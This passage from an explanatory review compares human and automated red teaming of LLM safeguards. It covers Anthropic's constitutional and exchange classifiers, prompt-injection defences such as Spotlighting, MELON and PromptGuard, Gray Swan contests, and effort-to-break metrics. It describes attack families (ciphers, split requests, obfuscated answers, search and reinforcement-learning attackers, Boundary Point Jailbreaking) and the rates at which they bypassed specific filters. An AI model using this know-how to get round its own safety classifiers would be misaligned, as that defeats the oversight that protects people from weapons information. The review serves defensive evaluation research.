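| Answers that make sense only with the question | Later testing of the 2025 design | Partly; Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that ask for them |

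A later collection of attacks fits this pattern. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty, the British and American government AI institutes and academic papers. Nineteen used ciphers, and the other nine used techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and adding software-optimised strings of text. Some used one technique and others combined several. The team chose the jailbreaks for breadth, so the counts do not show how often attackers use each type.

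Anthropic's software also combined techniques, but the combinations in the synthetic test were fixed. A person facing the classifiers could find out which half of a combination had failed, keep the half that worked, and continue until the whole attack passed.

### Did the automated tests really miss these weaknesses?

It is hard to establish that human attackers found weaknesses the automated tests had missed, because Anthropic has not reported running its synthetic attacks on the same classifiers that people broke. The invited bounty and the synthetic evaluation tested different versions, and Anthropic did not specify which version guarded the public demo. Cunningham and colleagues trained a new version of the two-classifier design for their red teaming, with rules covering all CBRN weapons and a smaller model as the output classifier. A synthetic test of the same system might have exposed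 the weaknesses that people found in it.

The synthetic test was also partly human work because it included techniques that Anthropic's staff had found while attacking prototypes. Some of its attacks succeeded, but nobody developed them further. No single transformation got the model to answer every question, yet a team in the public challenge built a universal jailbreak from similar techniques.

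So the automated test seems to have underestimated how far an attacker could take a known technique, though it was better at detecting the technique itself. The clearest exception is the software fault, which no test of the classifier alone could have found. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar view after working on several generations of the system. They value automated evaluations for quick iteration but warn that a team relying only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of cases.

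It is also unclear how much credit bounty participants deserve. They found the grader's weaknesses and filed the report that led to the discovery of the software fault, and outsiders won the public challenge. But Cunningham and colleagues attribute the reconstruction and obfuscation attacks only to "our additional testing". The paper credits two Anthropic employees with red-teaming the classifiers. It also thanks HackerOne's participants and three outside organisations that tested various versions: the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FAR.AI. Any of these people or groups could have found the attacks first.

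Before the bounty, Anthropic had also used outside organisations and individuals to evaluate its first candidates, which were ordinary language models instructed to act as filters. The evidence therefore lets us compare a fixed list of attacks with people of all kinds attacking a live system, but it doesn't let us separate out what a bounty adds to a company's own red team.

### How an exchange classifier closes the gap

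The old system used one classifier to score the question and another to score the answer, and blocked an exchange if either score crossed its threshold. An attack could get through if both scores stayed low, even when the answer was plainly harmful to someone who had read the question. Cunningham and colleagues fixed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

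Making the input and output classifiers more accurate helps only up to a point. If the question contains the key to a disguised answer, the output classifier lacks the information to decode it, and the input classifier never receives the answer. An exchange classifier takes both the question and the answer as input and computes a single score, h(q, a).

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. While the model writes, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens, each together with everything that came before it. This also helps against split requests, because the model often has to reassemble the pieces as it answers, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block.

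The team used its standard input classifier for this job, with no training specific to exchanges. The same kind of training worked better once the classifier could also read the answer, which is good evidence that the old design's problem was the limit on what each classifier could read. In red teaming, attackers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query as they had with the old design, though one jailbreak still got answers to all eight questions at half detail.

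Two other differences could account for some of the improvement. The exchange classifier read the answers with a larger model than the old output classifier used. It also guarded Claude Opus 4, while the two-classifier system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The team doubts that the guarded model mattered much, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. It did not test the effect of the larger model separately.

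The first exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a stronger one. The cascade, newer models and other optimisations together made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single exchange classifier.

The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model computes internally as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the final score is 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier, where z is each one's raw score. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a text-reading classifier's scores than two text-reading classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the two caught attacks that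 either alone would have missed.

### What the disguise costs the attacker

An attack that gets past the classifiers may still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among the four options would get about 25%, so the first attack left roughly a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left about half.

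Neither attack used the hardest kind of disguise, in which the answer makes sense only when read with the question. The large difference between the two attacks also worried the team, because it suggests that attackers can look for versions that do less damage.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had already named this loss and proposed a way to measure it in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Judging whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes rare expertise, so the researchers, from ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania, made models refuse harmless topics with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax is (B − J)/B, where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it does not refuse. By this formula, the jailbreak tax was about 56% and 34% for the two attacks on Claude Opus 4.

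Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of jailbreak on five sets of questions. The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and an attack's success rate did not predict it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally answers 93.9% of grade-school maths questions correctly. The most damaging attack used a second language model to rewrite each request until the target complied, and it cut that score by up to 91%, to roughly 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved most of the model's ability but got it to answer fewer than a fifth of the biology questions.

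This affects how to read the bounty scores, because a rubric that counts topics measures how much an answer covers, not whether it is correct. An attack could pass with half the detail and still give a novice instructions that fail. The automated rewriting attack and the bounty's vague rewording may also lose information in the same way, since both change the request until it gets through. However, the study's models refused because of instructions, fine-tuning or their ordinary safety training, and no classifiers were involved.

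Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy to jailbreaks as smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, found that this did not hold for newer models. They ran their 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions on biology and general science. For each attack they tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, set to think as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

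The studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study were ciphers applied by a fixed procedure, so the original question can be recovered. Weak models often fail to decode the text, while stronger ones succeed. Zhu and colleagues audited transcripts from three models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). If an attack changes the question itself, a more capable model will only answer the wrong question better. This would explain why model size did not help against the rewriting attack in the earlier study, though neither team tested this explanation.

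Even the strongest models lose some performance when jailbroken. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. In a preliminary trial on a task that required the model to act over many steps, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of an unguarded version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much jailbreaks impair models on long technical projects, the kind of work Anthropic's classifiers are meant to prevent.

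The jailbreaks that preserve the most of a model's ability do not necessarily get past a classifier. Zhu and colleagues ran each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology prompts and used Anthropic's latest deployed classifier to score the exchanges. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. Complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. One prompt-injection attack got through 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced their ability by 10% to 14%.

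An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking did better than all of them. Its software repeatedly queries the system and adjusts added text, leaving the question intact. It got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable. Their conclusion is easier to believe because it weakens an argument that Anthropic could have used in its own defence.

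## Do people beat automated attackers on the same defence?

In the most direct comparison published so far, a crowd of people beat an automated attacker, though it is much less clear that a typical member of the crowd did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of contestants and a search program attacking the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant broke each scenario, while the program broke 69% of them. The defences guarded against prompt injection, not requests for weapons information, and software did better than people in some other studies.

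The team came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and HackAPrompt, which runs red-teaming contests. They had little of their own to protect, since most of the defences they attacked were other people's. But every defence they broke supported their thesis that developers test against attackers who are too weak. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had succeeded only by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

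### How the team attacked twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Ten of the defences guard against prompt injection, mostly in AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads while working for somebody else, hoping the agent will obey it. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks.

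All the attacks follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, selects the best attempts and updates the next proposal. The automated attacks came in three families. Gradient-based methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for attempts that score well. Search methods keep a pool of attacks and use a language model to vary the promising ones. The team treats human red teaming as the same loop, with a person doing every step.

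For each defence, the team ran only the attack it thought most likely to work. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each target, and the search had at most 800 queries. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence.

| Defence | Approach | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | 99% |
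| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient-based | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
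| Protect AI detector | Separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate classifier | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate classifier | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the untrusted text disrupts a hidden task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Search | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

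The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four classifiers are for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the rates in the table are not a ranking. The original tests had revealed little of the defences' weakness, since most had reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents.

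The success rate also depended on the model being guarded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no added defence and between 47% and 81% with one. The team suspects that more parallel runs would have raised these figures.

The classifiers also disrupted ordinary tasks. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 74% of its tasks without a defence, but only 39% with either PIGuard or the Protect AI detector. Some of PIGuard's resistance to attacks may therefore come from blocking too much, as with Anthropic's prototype. But blocking too much was not enough to stop attacks, since the Protect AI detector disrupted just as many tasks and still let through 90% of the attacks.

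### Software broke defences that had trained on software's attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the closest of the 12 defences to automatic hardening, because their developers trained them on software-generated attacks. Automated attacks then broke all three almost every time. This is evidence against the idea that only human creativity can break an automatically hardened defence.

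Timing is a better explanation. The defenders had generated their attacks before or during training, while the new attackers responded to the finished defence. Nasr and colleagues point to the same pattern in image recognition, where training on weak or precomputed alterations to pictures failed as soon as somebody attacked the trained system directly. Training gave meaningful robustness only when it searched for new alterations at every step, and then only against the kind of alteration it had searched for. So the weak point may be the defender's attack generator, which stops improving when training ends, while an attacker's can keep improving.

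It is uncertain whether this applies to constitutional classifiers, because none was among the 12. Anthropic's text transformations are also a fixed set. Its automated red teaming did learn from earlier successes, but supplied very little of the training data. But a constitutional classifier learns to recognise dangerous chemistry as well as attacks. An attacker who disguises the question in a new way still has to get a recognisable answer past the output classifier.

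### The human contest

The contest had over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired a task from AgentDojo with a malicious instruction, and contestants had to write text that would make the agent carry it out. They typed the text into a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions in real time. The organisers hid the names of the models and did not tell contestants that a defence might be running. Software judged the results, and human judges heard appeals.

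The winner received $8,000. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, and deducted points for length, to keep contestants working on challenges they had already beaten. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge, although a few of the published success rates are 0.0%. Those could be rounded down if only one or two attacks succeeded among thousands.

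Success rates per attempt are a poor guide to how strong the defences were. In the PromptGuard challenge, contestants succeeded more often against the defended agent than the undefended one on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded in 23.8% of attempts with the classifier running and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so the difference probably arose because different people attempted the two versions, or because the same people had learned from attacking the undefended one first.

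### How fair is 100% against 69%?

The 100% figure treats all the contestants as one attacker, so a scenario counts as broken if anybody broke it. Usually fewer than 500 people tried any one scenario, but that still gave the crowd many independent starts, while the automated search had one. If each of N attackers independently has a probability p of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 300 attackers who each have a 1% chance, it is 95%. A crowd's combined success rate can therefore be close to 100% even if most of its members fail.

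Repeated runs would help the search in the same way. If three independent runs each had a 69% chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because some scenarios are probably hard for every run. Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot between runs and that the search would probably gain significantly from several attempts, but they did not test this.

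Comparing the search with individual contestants removes the group's advantage of numbers and most of the gap. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75% of them, about 22 against the search's 20, and the other two did worse than the search. A difference of two scenarios could easily disappear if either side tried again. The three were probably more committed than the average contestant, since they chose to attempt every scenario, and they did not spend equal effort on each one.

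Other conditions favoured the automated search. It received the classifiers' confidence scores when attacking them, while contestants didn't know that a classifier might exist. Contestants also had to keep their attacks short and let the agent finish its original task, though the comparison didn't apply the second requirement when counting successes. Even so, contestants as a group used queries more efficiently, and the best of them needed as few as 50 queries.

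The pooled figure is still the right one for deciding whether to rely on a defence, because it doesn't matter whether an exceptionally skilled attacker or the 300th amateur finds the weakness. A developer who had run only the search would have found no weakness in nine of the 29 scenarios, though all nine had one. The comparison is much weaker evidence that people are more inventive than software. On that question, the team separately observed that, at a glance, the search had used no strategy missing from the literature or the internet.

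### Prompt-injection detectors and weapons filters

Three of the four classifiers in the study are small models fine-tuned from BERT, an older type of language model, to recognise text that looks like an attack. Google has not published the design of the fourth, Model Armor. Anthropic built its 2025 prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable model.

The task is also harder in one respect, because an instruction to send an email is malicious only if the user didn't want the email, and a classifier can't determine that from the instruction alone. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notes. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, by contrast, are dangerous whoever asked for them. Anthropic's output classifier had a similar weakness when the meaning of an answer depended on the question, but an attacker had to work to create that situation.

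The attackers' goals differ as well. A prompt injection succeeds if the agent takes one action, whereas a universal jailbreak has to get detailed answers to nearly every question. These are all reasons not to expect the 90% success rates to carry over to constitutional classifiers. Whether people would still beat software there is a separate question, and the closest evidence favours software. In Zhu and colleagues' test against Anthropic's deployed classifier, the automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking did better than all the other jailbreaks. But the team replayed those other attacks, so nobody could adapt them.

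### The case for people in 2024

People had a much bigger lead in an earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that does red teaming commercially, and used experienced red teamers. They tested four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Up to three people tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked the results.

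The team ran six published automated attack methods and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. People still did better on all three defences where both were tested, by between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points. Pooling results cannot explain this gap, because the automated results were pooled too. Two of the automated methods could also use the model's internals, which the people could not see.

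People did better largely because they could hold a conversation with the model. They could send as many messages as they liked within 30 minutes, and about 92% of their successful jailbreaks took more than one. The automated attacks had a single message each and ran on default settings, without being adapted to the defences. Li and colleagues advise caution with the comparison because the set-ups differed.

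One of the defences, which the paper calls RR, is the method behind Circuit Breakers. People did better against it than the automated attackers of 2024, but a year later an automated attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded against Circuit Breakers in 100% of cases on the same benchmark. The two teams may have tested different versions, but it seems that people in 2024 were well ahead of weak automated attackers and that stronger ones were possible.

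A more lasting result is that automated attacks and human red teamers ranked two of the defences in opposite order. Cygnet, a closed model that the team accessed through the security company Gray Swan, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests and looked more robust than RR. Scale's red teamers broke Cygnet on 70.4% of requests, more often than they broke RR, so a developer choosing between the two on automated tests would have picked the one that did worse against people.

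Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of biology that could be misused. This is closer to the subjects that constitutional classifiers guard. The red teamers spent 240 hours on 43 questions, and their success rate was 25.6 points above that of the six automated methods combined. They found this work harder than the rest, and 30 minutes was not enough time for it. Li and colleagues think the red teamers lacked the technical background to ask for what they needed.

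### The case for automation in 2025

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* that attacks that used automation succeeded more often than manual ones. They work at Dreadnode, a security company, and analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of its training site, Crucible. The site has 30 language-model challenges, many of which ask the user to make a model reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved the challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Only about 5% of cases involved automation.

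Nobody assigned users to a method, so the team classified sessions as automated or manual afterwards. Sessions with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated, and those with ten or fewer as manual. Language models helped to classify the rest. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Some of automation's apparent advantage therefore comes from persistence, since a person who gives up after five tries counts as a manual failure. People who can write attack scripts probably also know more about attacking models.

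The bias could also run the other way. Mulla and colleagues note that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in minutes, so they tend to use scripts on the harder ones. This could also explain why manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

The paper recommends that people devise the strategies and software carry them out. Its figures only weakly support this, because users who combined manual and automated methods succeeded less often than those who only automated (63.1% against 76.9%). Perhaps people mix methods when they are stuck, which would lower their success rate. All of the "automated" attackers on Crucible were people who chose to write or run a program, so the study compares people who used automation with people who didn't.

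### Gray Swan's public contests

The largest body of human attacks comes from Gray Swan, which runs public contests and helps companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their models before release. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. An AI system judged the attempts, and experts at the institute handled difficult appeals. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded.

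Contestants got every model to commit every type of violation at least once. The organisers then collected the best attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most of the agents failed in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that people wrote for one system therefore often worked on others, and software could reuse them in bulk. The organisers did not run automated attackers for comparison, and the contest tested the agents' own resistance, not a separate safety classifier.

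*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up contest with stricter requirements. Attackers had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, also keep its final message from revealing the attack. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

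Comparing success rates across contests can easily mislead, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues for red teaming generally. Zou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 12.7% per user session, but the rate per attempt in the same contest is about 3.4%. The second contest's rate is about 3.2% per attempt, but its scenarios, models and rules were different, so the similarity means little.

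The averages also hide large differences in skill. In the second Gray Swan contest, a small number of skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports the same pattern in a ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a security training company. About 98% of active entrants solved the easiest of the 11 challenges and 34% solved the hardest. Of the 124 entrants who had solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the hardest one, compared with one of the other 93. A comparison between software and humans can therefore come out either way, depending on which group is used.

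### AI attackers in 2026

In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested their own AI attacker on scenarios that people had attacked in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios on the first try and 42.9% within ten tries, while contestants had averaged 1.0% per attempt. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached 76.2%, compared with contestants' 8.5% per attempt.

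The gap is large, but smaller than it looks. The test had only 21 scenarios, so 28.6% is six of them. The agent had prepared on 20 other scenarios from the same benchmark, while the contestants' average includes beginners, careless guesses and early drafts. A fairer test would count how many of the 21 scenarios the best contestant broke within ten attempts, but the study does not report this. It does show that a good AI attacker now easily beats the average entrant.

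Other AI attackers have become more capable or cheaper to use. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-Red, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning against many different defenders, using computing power comparable to that needed to fine-tune a frontier model. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), from Dreadnode, describes an agent that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85%. It also cites an earlier benchmark in which AI models solved up to 61% of 70 red-teaming challenges, and solved the hard ones over 5,000 times more efficiently than people. Dreadnode sells this kind of automation, and the three-hour run did not include human attackers for comparison.

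Network security offers a cleaner comparison, though of a different skill. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. Here too, the top human beat the best agent, ARTEMIS, which came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with graphical interfaces.

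Published comparisons seldom fully equalise conditions for human and AI attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed the instructions that organisers give to each. People usually work in a chat window with long instructions about a specific domain. AI attackers more often get a general brief to cause harm and direct programmatic access to the target. These differences in instructions and access may therefore explain part of any measured gap between people and AI.

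### Where the balance stands late in 2026

In Nasr and colleagues' study, the best individual beat a 2025 automated search by about two scenarios out of 29, but the search had only one run and no specialised training. A current AI attacker would probably close that gap. The crowd's advantage should last longer because hundreds of people start with different ideas, though extra automated runs can provide some of that variety. The question is still open for the defences that most concern Anthropic, because none of the studies here tested skilled people and a strong AI attacker, with equal budgets and feedback, against a classifier that guards weapons information.

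Developers already use both human and automated attackers, although it is not settled which do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, covers Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, and Gray Swan's human contests, which were running several times a year by 2026. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the second contest, calls such events "a unique way" to assess security under attack.

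Finding people for human contests is getting harder, however. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company had launched its biggest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told him that in 2024 a clever red teamer could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. He said models have since become much more robust and attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to try. Fredrikson has an interest in describing the work as difficult, but his account is consistent with a small group of experts dominating the results.

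Human and automated attacks are also becoming harder to separate. Some participants in Anthropic's 2024 bounty already used other language models to develop their attacks, and developers can train automated attackers on human-written attacks. Gray Swan's new rules require a human participant to drive each agent under test, so its results will not show what AI attackers can do unsupervised.

How much a person adds to an AI attacker seems to depend on what the person knows. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a team that gave its AI system only the text of a hacking challenge and did no better than fully autonomous agents. Against a weapons classifier, useful knowledge would include chemistry or biology, which Scale's red teamers mostly lacked. A bounty that recruits people for their prompting skill may therefore select for work that software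 can increasingly do, and miss the expertise that would make a human-AI team stronger.

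## What does the effort needed to break a classifier measure?

Effort-to-break is the time, money or attempts that attackers spend before they defeat a defence. Developers use it because a good classifier fails so rarely on ordinary text that routine testing cannot distinguish it from a slightly worse one. The result depends on the attackers as well as the classifier, and for Anthropic's classifiers it is usually based on a few successful attacks.

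### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, timed people breaking a classifier almost three years before Anthropic published its own work. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for a program that continues stories. The program read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and the filter had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. Ordinary contractors could judge whether a continuation did so, which let the team check every claimed failure.

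The team trained the filter on about 166,000 labelled snippets and hardened it in three rounds. First, contractors wrote injurious snippets that got past the filter. Then GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that also got past. In the last round, contractors rewrote snippets using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

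Random testing could not show whether this had helped. On about 100,000 fresh snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the original filter and the fully hardened one each missed two. So the team measured how long people took to find a new failure. Over 14 days, contractors attacked four versions of the filter. Each contractor switched versions daily, in random order. They did not know which version they faced, and the team rescaled the scores so that the pass mark always looked the same. Contractors clocked in, and the software clocked them out after five minutes without activity. Other contractors checked that each submitted snippet described an injury.

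The average time per break, calculated as total time divided by the number of successful rewrites, was 13 minutes for the original filter and 26 for the hardened one. In a smaller trial without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The 95% intervals for the tool-assisted times are narrow (12 to 14 minutes and 24 to 29 minutes) because there were many breaks. The timed sessions produced 1,584 snippets, of which about 84% were injurious, or roughly 1,300 breaks across the four versions.

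The time needed to break a filter also depends heavily on the attackers' equipment. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to break the hardened filter, while contractors without it had needed 20 to break the original. Giving attackers the tool cancelled most of the gain from hardening.

### Why Redwood changed its mind

Four months later, the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote that the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been too positive (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*). He suspected that much of the measured gain came from the filter learning to recognise the style of the project's own attacks, without necessarily becoming more robust to others. The team had updated the filter only once while contractors were collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors had found a simple tactic and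 kept repeating it. Someone who repeats a tactic the filter has learned to recognise will take longer to succeed, but a newcomer with a different tactic may not.

The breaks were also mild. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so the contractors stayed close to the border of what counts as an injury. After the paper came out, a Redwood researcher used the same tool to write a clearly injurious example in about 40 minutes. The filter put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below its rejection thresholds of roughly 0.2%.

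The 26 minutes therefore measured how long contractors took to find a weak failure of a familiar kind. Although the number was accurate, it misled Redwood about how robust the filter was.

### Four ways to state the effort

Suppose attackers spend H hours in total, send n queries and find k breaks. The table gives four common ways to turn these numbers into a measure, with an example of each.

| Form | How to calculate it | Example |
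|---|---|---|
| Time to first break | Hours that all attackers have spent when one of them first succeeds | About 3,700 hours in Anthropic's public challenge |
| Mean time per break | H/k | 26 minutes for Redwood's hardened filter |
| Breaks per thousand attempts | 1,000 × k/n | 0.0187 for Anthropic's two-classifier design in later red teaming |
| Money per break | Attackers' costs, or the organiser's payments, divided by k | $13,750 in the public challenge, which paid four entrants $55,000 |

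If breaks arrive at a constant rate, the time to first break and the mean time per break estimate the same quantity. The time to first break is a much worse estimate because it uses only one event. Even with a constant rate, a first break after 3,700 hours is compatible at the 95% level with a true mean time per break anywhere between about 1,000 and 146,000 hours.

In the public challenge, the two forms give different results. Four entrants passed all eight levels within about 3,700 hours, so the mean time per pass was about 925 hours, a quarter of the time to the first pass. All four finished on the last two of the seven days. If passes had been equally likely on every day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%, so an hour of work was clearly less likely to produce a pass on the first day than on the sixth. Entrants needed time to learn how the defence behaved and to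 work through the levels, and Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day.

Money per break would matter most to somebody deciding whether they can afford an attack, but contest payments measure it badly because the organiser sets the prize in advance and most participants earn nothing. Anthropic's payments came to about $15 per hour of work in the public challenge and about $20 in the invited bounty, and few skilled security professionals would accept a contract at those rates. Participants also work for reputation, curiosity and the chance of a large prize, none of which a criminal group could rely on when hiring.

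### What zero breaks in 3,000 hours shows

In the best-known result about constitutional classifiers, Sharma and colleagues reported no universal jailbreaks after people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break the prototype. With no breaks, the mean time per break is undefined, but the result can still give an upper limit on the rate of such jailbreaks.

If breaks arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in H hours is e^(−λH). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on λ, which is ln(20)/H, or about 3/H. With H = 3,000, the bound is about one break per 1,000 hours.

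The bounty is good evidence that people like its participants would not have broken the prototype much more often than once per 1,000 hours. We can't tell from the result whether the true rate is one break per 1,000 hours or one per million. Ten people working full-time would also need only two and a half weeks to put in 1,000 hours.

The bound depends on the estimate of hours. It is one break per 1,600 hours at the team's central estimate, and one per 800 hours at the lower end of the team's range if participants overstated their time by a third.

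The measured effort depends on the definition of a break. Counting only the nine reports that answered more than six of the ten questions would give a rate of one break per 520 hours. Redwood had the same difficulty, because a time per break means little until someone has decided how bad a failure must be to count.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's production system, also without finding an attack that answered all eight questions at half detail. By the same formula, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, which is weaker than the bound for the prototype. The newer result is still more useful, because the production system refuses far less ordinary traffic than the prototype did.

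### Anthropic's four later campaigns

The 1,736 hours come from the last of four red-teaming campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues describe, each against a different system. The campaigns varied a lot in size, so the team mainly measures high-risk vulnerabilities (attacks that answer at least six of the eight questions at half detail) per thousand queries.

| | Two classifiers | Exchange classifier | Cascade | Production system |
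|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Rate per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| 95% interval for the rate | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 at half detail | 1 at half detail | None at an unguarded model's level of detail | None at half detail |
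| Reported discovery time | 27 hours on average for those four | 100 hours for that one | 33 hours on average for the high-risk vulnerabilities | 30 hours for the only one |
| Questions | Original eight | Original eight | Four of the eight replaced | Four of the eight replaced |
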